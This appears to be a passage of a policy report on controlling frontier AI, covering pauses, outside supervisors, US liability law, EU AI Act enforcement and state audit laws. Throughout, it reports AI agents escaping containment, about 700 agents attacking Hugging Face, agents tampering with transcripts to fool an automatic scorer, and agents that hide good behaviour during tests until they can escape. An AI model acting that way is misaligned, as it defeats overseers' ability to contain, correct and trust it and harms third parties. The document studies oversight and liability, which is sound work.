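Companies could lose less by pausing together, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Amodei's plan has three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide. He acknowledges that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support. The New Indian Express describes this as a request for an antitrust waiver.

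The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects to AI companies slowing down together, even if the law allows it. It argues that the rules Amodei favours would impose costs that only large, established companies could afford, which would protect Anthropic from newcomers. This is a good reason not to let the leading companies set the pace of progress among themselves. It is a weaker objection to a limit that a legislature sets for everyone, though incumbents would try to influence that too. Amodei prefers regulation that also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. Antitrust law was no obstacle to the pauses of 2026 because each company acted alone.

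### An outsider with the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the companies themselves decide when to stop and when to resume. They want every developer to state publicly who inside the company can say no, who outside it can, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. Each answer must include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has used or tested one, the company may say so instead. OpenAI's August announcement would not meet these requirements, because it makes whole teams responsible for pausing and names no person.

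The outside power would belong to a supervisor working inside each company. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have an employee's access and could report what they found. The supervisor could also halt training runs above a set amount of computing power, releases of models above a set capability level, and autonomous agents operating outside a sandbox. Participating companies would pay the supervisors through a common fund, so that none paid its own. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic, by contrast, is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

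Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies at first only to publish who holds each power, how long each new system took to build, and how long an independent team took to check it. The power to stop would come later, by contract, and take effect once enough companies had signed. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad, and that lasting oversight will need legislation. They also want evidence that the power works, because a supervisor may never use it. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023.

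The paper openly assumes that AI systems can be technically controlled. It says that a named person cannot stop what they cannot see, or shut down a system built to resist it, and it leaves containment, monitoring and reliable shutdown to others. But the three stops depend on technical control to different degrees. Refusing to let a training run start requires nothing from the AI system, so a supervisor who knew about the run could still refuse it if technical control failed completely. Blocking a release requires tests that reveal what the model can do, and a secure place to keep it. Halting agents that are already running requires a shutdown mechanism that works.

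No one has tested whether companies would accept such a supervisor. The paper supports its design with fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to product recalls, but concedes that neither these nor the theories it draws on show that the measures would work for AI. Three of its authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord created no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

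Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use, and keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an external auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord does not establish a common testing method or auditor. It keeps people who could order a stop better informed, but no layer gives an outsider that power.

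Little that has followed can be credited to the accord. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry, but Anthropic had committed to working with them before the signing. His essay also called for legislation on audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself, so at least one signatory does not regard the accord as enough.

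### The five questions

1. Whose conduct does the lever act on? A voluntary pause binds only the company that makes it. The accord covers six companies, which can ignore it without legal penalty.

2. What must the company be able to do? Declining to train or release a model takes little control over it. Ending a run takes a working stop, and in September only the manual one worked. To resume responsibly, it must also be able to tell whether its repairs are good enough.

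3. What must the state be able to see? In 2026 it depended largely on what companies chose to report. To enforce a pause, it would need to know whether a company was training a model, and The New Indian Express points out that a data centre doing so looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes. Evaluators inside the company could tell the difference if they were free to report it.

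4. Does the lever act before harm becomes irreversible? OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it. Its training pauses came after agents had escaped, which was early enough only because those escapes did limited damage.

5. What happens if the system works against its operator? A model that nobody has trained cannot resist. Once one is running, a pause depends on staff noticing a problem and being able to shut the model down. The weakness that METR and Redwood Research found could have kept them from noticing.

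## Liability for what autonomous agents do in the United States

The Trump administration would rather let courts hold AI companies liable for harm than write new safety rules. Being liable means having to pay for harm or, in criminal law, facing punishment for it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would be more effective than such rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Bessent said in September that the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield" and that they "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff*).

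A company that has no way of making its agents safe can still abstain to some degree by running fewer of them. Liability gives it a reason to do so only if it expects to pay for what they do, and American law is unclear on when it would have to. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but Eastland reports that it did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

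### What existing law covers

Nobody can sue, fine or jail an AI agent, because it is not a legal person. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, predicts that courts will look for a responsible human or company instead. It cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's argument that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer.

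The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, is a poor fit for agents. It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and people who lose at least $5,000 can sue under it. Dickinson Wright points out that an agent doesn't intend anything in the usual legal sense, and that the company running it may not know what the agent is doing. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

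A victim suing for negligence must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm, but does not have to show intent. Few precedents establish how careful an AI company has to be, or how courts should divide responsibility between the developer of a model and the business that deploys it. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's contracts make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause can shift the cost between the provider and its customer, but it does not bind an outsider whose systems the agent damages.

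Product liability is another possibility. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed. But in many states, a victim who claims that a product's design was defective must show that a reasonable safer design existed. If nobody knows how to build a safer agent, that claim may fail. Product liability also normally applies only to products that a company has sold or distributed, but most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never released.

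Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred those who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. The law does not create strict liability. Defendants can still dispute causation and argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, and a victim who alleges negligence must still prove carelessness.

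### Lawsuits and investigations

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is using AB 316 in a suit it filed against OpenAI on 29 September. LASST claims OpenAI broke California's hacking law, which covers a company that "knowingly" causes unauthorised access. AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it does not settle whether OpenAI knew what they were doing.

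LASST sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face after Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action, according to Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST relies on California's unfair competition law and asks for an injunction, a court order that would bar OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission. Private plaintiffs under that law must have lost money or property, and LASST was not the target of the attack, so OpenAI is likely to challenge LASST's right to sue. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

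California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September in an inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. He sued the company on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance (unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares). According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more often than it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. California wants financial penalties and court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

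The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws a day earlier. These laws are most useful against a company that has exaggerated how safe its product is. A company that is honest about the danger could avoid a deception claim without making its agents safer.

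Florida's 1 June suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT alleges negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Dickinson Wright reports that the state also wants a temporary injunction barring OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved.

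### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close the gap in federal hacking law. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

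Accounts of Hawley's bill differ on whose recklessness matters. MeriTalk's summary applies the word to the agent, which would require courts to look for a state of mind in software. Hawley wrote of users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, and a court could judge a user's recklessness in the usual way. He has also promoted the principle "if you break it, you pay for it", which describes strict liability. His bill is less strict, since a developer with reasonable safeguards does not pay.

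Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

Two other proposals would extend product liability. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. A discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would allow claims against developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), the draft would also make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable. It would excuse victims from proving that a safer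 design existed if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable", which would help someone suing over a system that nobody knows how to make safe.

| Proposal | What would make a developer liable | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Lack of reasonable safeguards when it had reason to know of hacking ability | Announced on 1 October; not law |
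| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Harm, even if it took reasonable care | Draft released in early October; not law |
| AI LEAD Act (Hawley and Durbin) | Harm that supports a product liability claim | Introduced in 2025; not law |
| Trump America AI Act (Blackburn) | Negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty | Discussion draft from March; not law |

Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, but they will lack the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sees bipartisan interest in several areas but considers the scope and timing of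 any law uncertain. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. A liability bill may still have better prospects than a licensing bill, because his officials defend liability as the alternative to regulation.

### Why the choice of rule matters

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell distinguished between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Strict liability and negligence can both encourage care, but negligence does less to limit how much of an activity people do, because someone who has taken reasonable care owes nothing for the harm they still cause.

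Suppose an agent earns its operator $3 million a year and causes $5 million a year in expected harm to others, and no known precaution reduces that harm. Under negligence, the operator has taken every reasonable precaution, so it pays nothing and keeps running the agent. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $5 million, so it switches the agent off. If the agent earned $8 million, the operator would keep running it under either rule, but under strict liability it would compensate the victims. Unlike a ban, strict liability therefore allows uses that are worth more than the harm they cause.

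This is the strongest case for liability as an answer to the control thesis, because the operator only needs to know roughly how much the agent's actions will cost.

A court could also decide that running the agent at all was careless. Shavell thought courts seldom judge activities in this way, because they would have to weigh the value of the whole activity rather than check whether someone omitted a precaution. Courts sometimes find that a whole industry has been careless. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios that could receive weather reports, although few tugboats had them. But those radios were cheap and already on the market, and it would be harder to blame a company for lacking a safeguard that nobody had invented.

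Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee that agents work so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Companies use other AI systems to monitor them instead. A court might conclude that reasonable care requires only this kind of monitoring, even if it misses a great deal. The Hawley-Murphy bill has the same ambiguity, because "reasonable safeguards" could mean the best ones available or ones good enough to make the agent safe to run.

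Strict liability may discourage uses of agents that are good for society as a whole, because the operator pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. It also gives potential victims of an attack less reason to secure their computers if they expect full compensation. Courts can reduce the second problem by awarding less to victims who were careless. The first is harder to solve, and it matters most for research whose results anyone can use.

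### Wild animals and dangerous activities

Courts have long held owners strictly liable for harm from things they cannot make safe. In May v. Burdett (1846), an English court allowed a woman to recover damages for a monkey bite without proving that the monkey's owners had been careless in guarding it, because they had kept an animal they knew was dangerous. In modern American law, the owner of a wild animal such as a tiger is strictly liable for the physical harm that its dangerous nature causes, even if the cage was well built. A dog's owner is usually strictly liable only if they knew that the particular dog was dangerous, although many states have stricter rules for bites.

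Legislators could adapt either rule for AI. They could treat highly capable agents like tigers and make their operators strictly liable from the start. Or they could treat agents like dogs and make operators strictly liable only once they knew that a model tended to break out of its limits. OpenAI would find it hard to deny knowing this about its research model after July 2026.

A second group of rules covers abnormally dangerous activities. These rules go back to Rylands v. Fletcher (1868), in which a mill owner had to pay after water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. American courts apply them mainly to activities such as blasting. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

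The requirement about reasonable care gives a victim a reason to prove that nobody can reliably control frontier AI. A company that says this publicly helps establish that running frontier AI is abnormally dangerous. If the company instead says that good engineering can keep its agents within limits, a victim can ask why its own engineering failed.

Judge Richard Posner explained the purpose of strict liability in a 1990 case about a chemical that leaked from a railway tank car in Chicago. When care cannot prevent accidents, he wrote, strict liability gives people a reason to move the activity, change it or do less of it. But he refused to apply it in that case, because ordinary care would have prevented the leak. A court could say the same about the Hugging Face break-in, which basic security measures would probably have stopped. Negligence might then be enough for that case, as Tucker and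 colleagues believe, but not for a later one in which the operator had done everything it could.

These rules would be hard to apply to AI agents. They cover physical harm, while most damage from hacking is lost data, lost business and the cost of repairs. The exception for activities in common use could also exclude AI agents as more businesses adopt them. Courts could extend the rules by analogy, but a statute like Trahan's would be quicker and more predictable. Even under a statute, victims would need someone to sue, and some systems may have no identifiable operator.

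### When the harm is larger than the company

Strict liability makes a company take account of harm only up to the amount it can pay. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell analysed in a 1986 article of that name.

Suppose a firm has assets of $50 billion, and its AI system has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. For $200 million a year, the firm can buy a precaution that halves that chance.

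| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Expected payment by the firm | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |

The precaution costs less than half of what it saves society but eight times what it saves the firm, so a firm that cares only about its own costs will not buy it, even under perfectly enforced strict liability. The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $400 billion to lose.

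Limited assets also weaken a firm's incentive not to run a dangerous system at all. If no precaution existed and the system earned $300 million a year, society would be better off without it, since the expected harm is $1 billion. But the firm would keep running it, because it expects to pay only $50 million. Bessent used the example of companies that warn of a 10% chance of human extinction and then ask for relief from liability. He is right that they should not get it, but extinction is the extreme case of this problem, since no court would remain to order payment.

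Criminal law can threaten executives with prison even when their company cannot pay damages. Murphy says that under his bill, the heads of big AI companies would face prison if they did not develop AI responsibly. But prosecutors would still have to show that the company lacked reasonable safeguards. Few people would accept jailing an executive who had taken every reasonable precaution, so criminal penalties are least suitable for harms that occur despite such precautions, where strict liability is most needed.

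### Insurance, pooled funds and punitive damages

A state could require AI companies to carry liability insurance. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the company, insist on precautions and charge more for dangerous systems. If the firm in the example had to carry $200 billion of cover on top of its own assets, $250 billion would be available after a disaster. The precaution would then save the firm and its insurer $125 million a year, which is still less than it costs. It would break even with $350 billion of cover.

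Insurers are unlikely to offer that much. The insurance broker Aon put the combined capital of all the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, at about $715 billion at the end of 2024, and that capital also has to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Insurers set prices from records of past losses, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Many customers may also run the same model, so one flaw could cause thousands of claims at once. An insurer that cannot tell a safe system from a dangerous one has to charge both the same price, which gives its customers less reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would work better for moderate losses, because it would keep small firms from taking risks they could never pay for. If no insurer would cover a system at any price, the requirement would effectively ban it.

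The nuclear industry shares the cost of large accidents under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of a large American reactor buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that level and leaves any further compensation to Congress.

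A fund like this pays victims more than one company could, and it gives companies a reason to watch their competitors. But there are many reactors and only a handful of companies that build frontier AI. If six firms like the one in the example pooled all their assets, they would have $300 billion. The precaution would then save the group $150 million a year, which still isn't enough for them to buy it. The cap is also the kind of liability shield that Bessent rejects. It does less harm in the nuclear industry because a federal regulator licenses every reactor and sets its safety standards, so the country doesn't depend on liability to make operators careful.

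*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Companies would be strictly liable for harms from abnormally dangerous AI activities. When a smaller harm came close to being much worse, courts would also award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, and would base the amount on the larger risk the company had taken. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement.

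Suppose the system in the example also has a 10% chance each year of causing a smaller accident of the same type that does $10 million in damage. Under strict liability, the firm already expects to pay $50 million of the $1 billion in expected catastrophic harm. To charge it for the other $950 million, a court would have to award $9.5 billion in punitive damages each time the smaller accident happened, an amount the firm could pay. If the precaution also halved the chance of the smaller accident, it would now save the firm about $500 million a year, so the firm would buy it.

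American constitutional law makes such awards difficult. The punitive damages in this example are 950 times the victim's loss, and the Supreme Court said in State Farm v. Campbell (2003) that few awards of ten times the loss or more would be lawful. The Court has allowed higher ratios when the conduct could have done much greater harm, as in 1993, when it upheld $10 million in punitive damages in a case with $19,000 in actual losses. But a court would need a believable estimate of the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

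The proposal also depends on small accidents being warning signs of large ones, so it would do nothing about a system that behaved well until it caused a catastrophe. A company might train its models to avoid minor incidents without making a major one less likely, which is why Weil would reserve the largest awards for cases where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. The proposal would also give companies more reason to hide near misses. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like the kind of case Weil has in mind, but Hugging Face chose not to sue. The prospect of a multibillion-dollar award might have persuaded the company to sue, or led to a private settlement from which the public learned nothing.

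### The five questions

1. Whose conduct does the lever act on? Liability can reach both the developer and the operator, but American courts have not settled how to divide responsibility between them. Strict liability for developers would remove much of the doubt for victims, and the companies could then share the cost by contract.

2. What must that person be able to do? Under negligence, a company has to take whatever precautions are reasonable, which may be very few if nobody knows how to control the system. Strict liability requires the company only to pay. It can avoid paying by not running the system, which takes no technical control as long as the system is not already running.

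3. What must the state be able to see? A court needs to know whose system caused the harm. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers traced an attack on the software registry RubyGems in May 2026 to OpenAI's agents, partly because some of the packages had "oai" in their names. Agents that left no such clues would be harder to trace. Strict liability spares the court from judging the company's precautions, but it doesn't identify the culprit.

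4. Does the lever act before harm becomes irreversible? The threat of damages can change a company's conduct in advance, but only up to the amount that the company can lose. An injunction can act earlier, as Florida's request shows, provided that a judge accepts the evidence of danger before the disaster occurs.

5. What happens if the system works against its operator? The operator would still owe compensation under strict liability, much as the owner of an escaped tiger does. The debt would not stop the system, and the system could make the case harder to prove by tampering with the records that a court would rely on.

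## Approval and audit laws in the European Union and the American states

Liability influences a company mostly through what it expects to pay if something goes wrong, but a government can also require precautions beforehand, such as testing a model, reporting the results or admitting an auditor. The European Union's AI Act ties such duties to AI models, while California, New York and Illinois impose them on large developers. None of these laws requires a licence to release a frontier model, although the EU can order a company to withdraw one.

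### What the EU requires

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and stricter rules for those that may pose "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model falls under the stricter rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, though this threshold may not stay useful for long. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, from the European Commission, lists loss of control among these risks.

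A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Every signatory must assess the risk of loss of control, which in the Code includes being unable to modify a model. The company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model, and sends a report with its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It promises to keep developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risk acceptable by its own standard. Otherwise, it must add safeguards or hold back.

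The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, access models to evaluate them, require safeguards, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a company solely for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with companies as its first choice.

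### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which was a Saturday.) More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the developers of the most advanced models received questions about outside evaluation, monitoring and security, including whether they run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

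On 11 September a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "make sure that they get their advanced models under control". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A company can obey a recall by taking its model off the market, but it may not know how to get the model under control.

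On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had experienced, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

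A company can't report a breach until it knows about it, which limits any reporting duty. Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI learned that its model was involved in the Hugging Face break-in nine days after the break-in began. Better monitoring, rather than a shorter deadline, would have reduced that delay.

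The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission had not yet found a breach or fined anyone. The AI Office may also be too small for the job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the organisation Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

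### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The company must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report such dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

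New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's text closely but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to receive the reports. The stronger version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a company to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after negotiating changes that removed this prohibition, which was the part closest to an approval rule.

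Illinois' SB 315 adds independent audits, which the other two laws don't require. How much technical insight an auditor needs depends on what the audit covers. An auditor can use records and interviews to check whether a company followed its own framework, for instance whether staff suspended a test after a severe alert. Such a check requires no special insight into the model and would have been useful at OpenAI in early July. But a company can pass it by writing an undemanding framework and following it. An auditor who must confirm that the model will stay within its limits has a much harder job, as does an auditor working voluntarily under the White House accord.

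### The case for regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to the companies that develop it rather than to particular models. They suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced AI. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and legislators can measure spending more easily than danger.

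One of their reasons is that nobody can say exactly what counts as a new model. Developers retrain models, combine them and attach them to other software, so a duty that applies to each new model will be either unworkable or easy to avoid. A company could instead report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it is training, storing or running. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn against rules that apply only once a model has shown a dangerous property, because a developer could avoid such rules by not looking for the property.

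Ball and Ramakrishnan's other main reason is that much of the risk comes from how a company works. A rule about models would not cover an employee who sabotages safety systems or a company that fails to guard a valuable algorithm. It also might not cover a danger that two models create together, such as a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that does. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs rarely change in that way after they leave the factory, so approving them one at a time makes sense.

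The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument. The shared login, the package store with a route to the internet and the decision to restart the tests were all part of OpenAI's operations. No evaluation of a single agent would have shown that about 700 of them would work together to attack another company.

Ball and Ramakrishnan address the objection that a company could split itself into smaller firms to stay under the threshold. They reply that courts already have ways of treating related firms as one, and that so few companies build frontier AI that such a split would be obvious. They admit that they don't have a very good answer to the problem of dangerous capabilities spreading to companies far behind the frontier.

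In practice, regulating models and regulating companies overlap. California's law uses a model's training compute to decide which companies it covers, then regulates how those companies behave. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this mixture a sensible intermediate step. The EU's Code is based on a law about models but also requires a company-wide safety framework. Choosing between the two designs does not settle how strict the rules should be, since rules for companies could range from simple disclosure to the licences and constant inspections of nuclear power.

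### Models that stay inside the company

Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and there is disagreement about whether the AI Act covers such a model. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, so specialists think it does not cover these incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official thinks the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market.

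Under the official's reading, oddly, a company would have a duty to contain its test models only after failing to contain them. Bloomberg's sources mention another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support because it covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. This is the better argument for the Commission, since it concerns what the companies did before anything escaped, but a court would still have to reconcile it with the research exemption. The exemption is harder to claim for the other agents, which ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

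California's law is clearer. A large developer's framework must cover risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. These duties apply whether or not the developer releases the model.

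The rules on reporting incidents are narrower. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents' tampering with transcripts might qualify, but OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and that this made no catastrophe more likely. A company could therefore lose control of hundreds of agents for several days and have a fair argument that it need not report this to California.

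### When the applicant cannot show that a system is safe

A regulator with the power to license AI systems could refuse an application without knowing whether the system was dangerous. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, withheld approval and kept asking for better evidence of safety before anyone had shown that the drug caused severe birth defects. The company had to prove that the drug was safe, so she could keep it off the market without proof that it was harmful.

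Approving a system is harder, because the regulator needs meaningful evidence. In *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024), Reuel, Soder and colleagues compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the technology of the time, and found that governments were proposing measures that depended on technical tools nobody had yet developed. The European Commission now has the legal power to evaluate a frontier model, but a finding of no problems is only as reliable as the test used.

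In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that no such test can exist for some systems, namely agents that choose whatever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period.

1. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach if people cannot interfere, so a sufficiently capable agent of this kind has a reason to escape human control.
2. Such an agent may recognise a test and behave well until it has a real opportunity to escape.
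3. A test that offers no real opportunity tells the regulator little, and a test that does offer one is dangerous.
4. The regulator therefore cannot establish safely that the agent is safe.

They conclude that states should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should tightly control the resources needed to build them. A licensing system that followed this advice would refuse every application to build such agents, so in practice it would be a ban, and it would not require anyone to control the agents.

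The events of 2026 only partly fit the argument. The ExploitGym runs were a test that led to a real attack on another company, which is the danger in the third step. But the agents misbehaved within hours and left a long written record of it, whereas the argument expects agents to behave well until they have an opportunity. Cohen and colleagues could answer that more capable agents would be more careful. This is plausible, but it means that the worst cases would produce the least evidence.

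The third step also has a gap. Testers can build a decoy that looks like a real chance to escape but leads nowhere, as OpenAI did when it tested Astra. A decoy is safe and informative as long as the agent believes it is real, so much depends on how well agents can recognize decoys. The proposal also needs to distinguish legally between the agents it forbids and those companies already sell, which plan further ahead with each generation.

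### Safety cases and models that recognise tests

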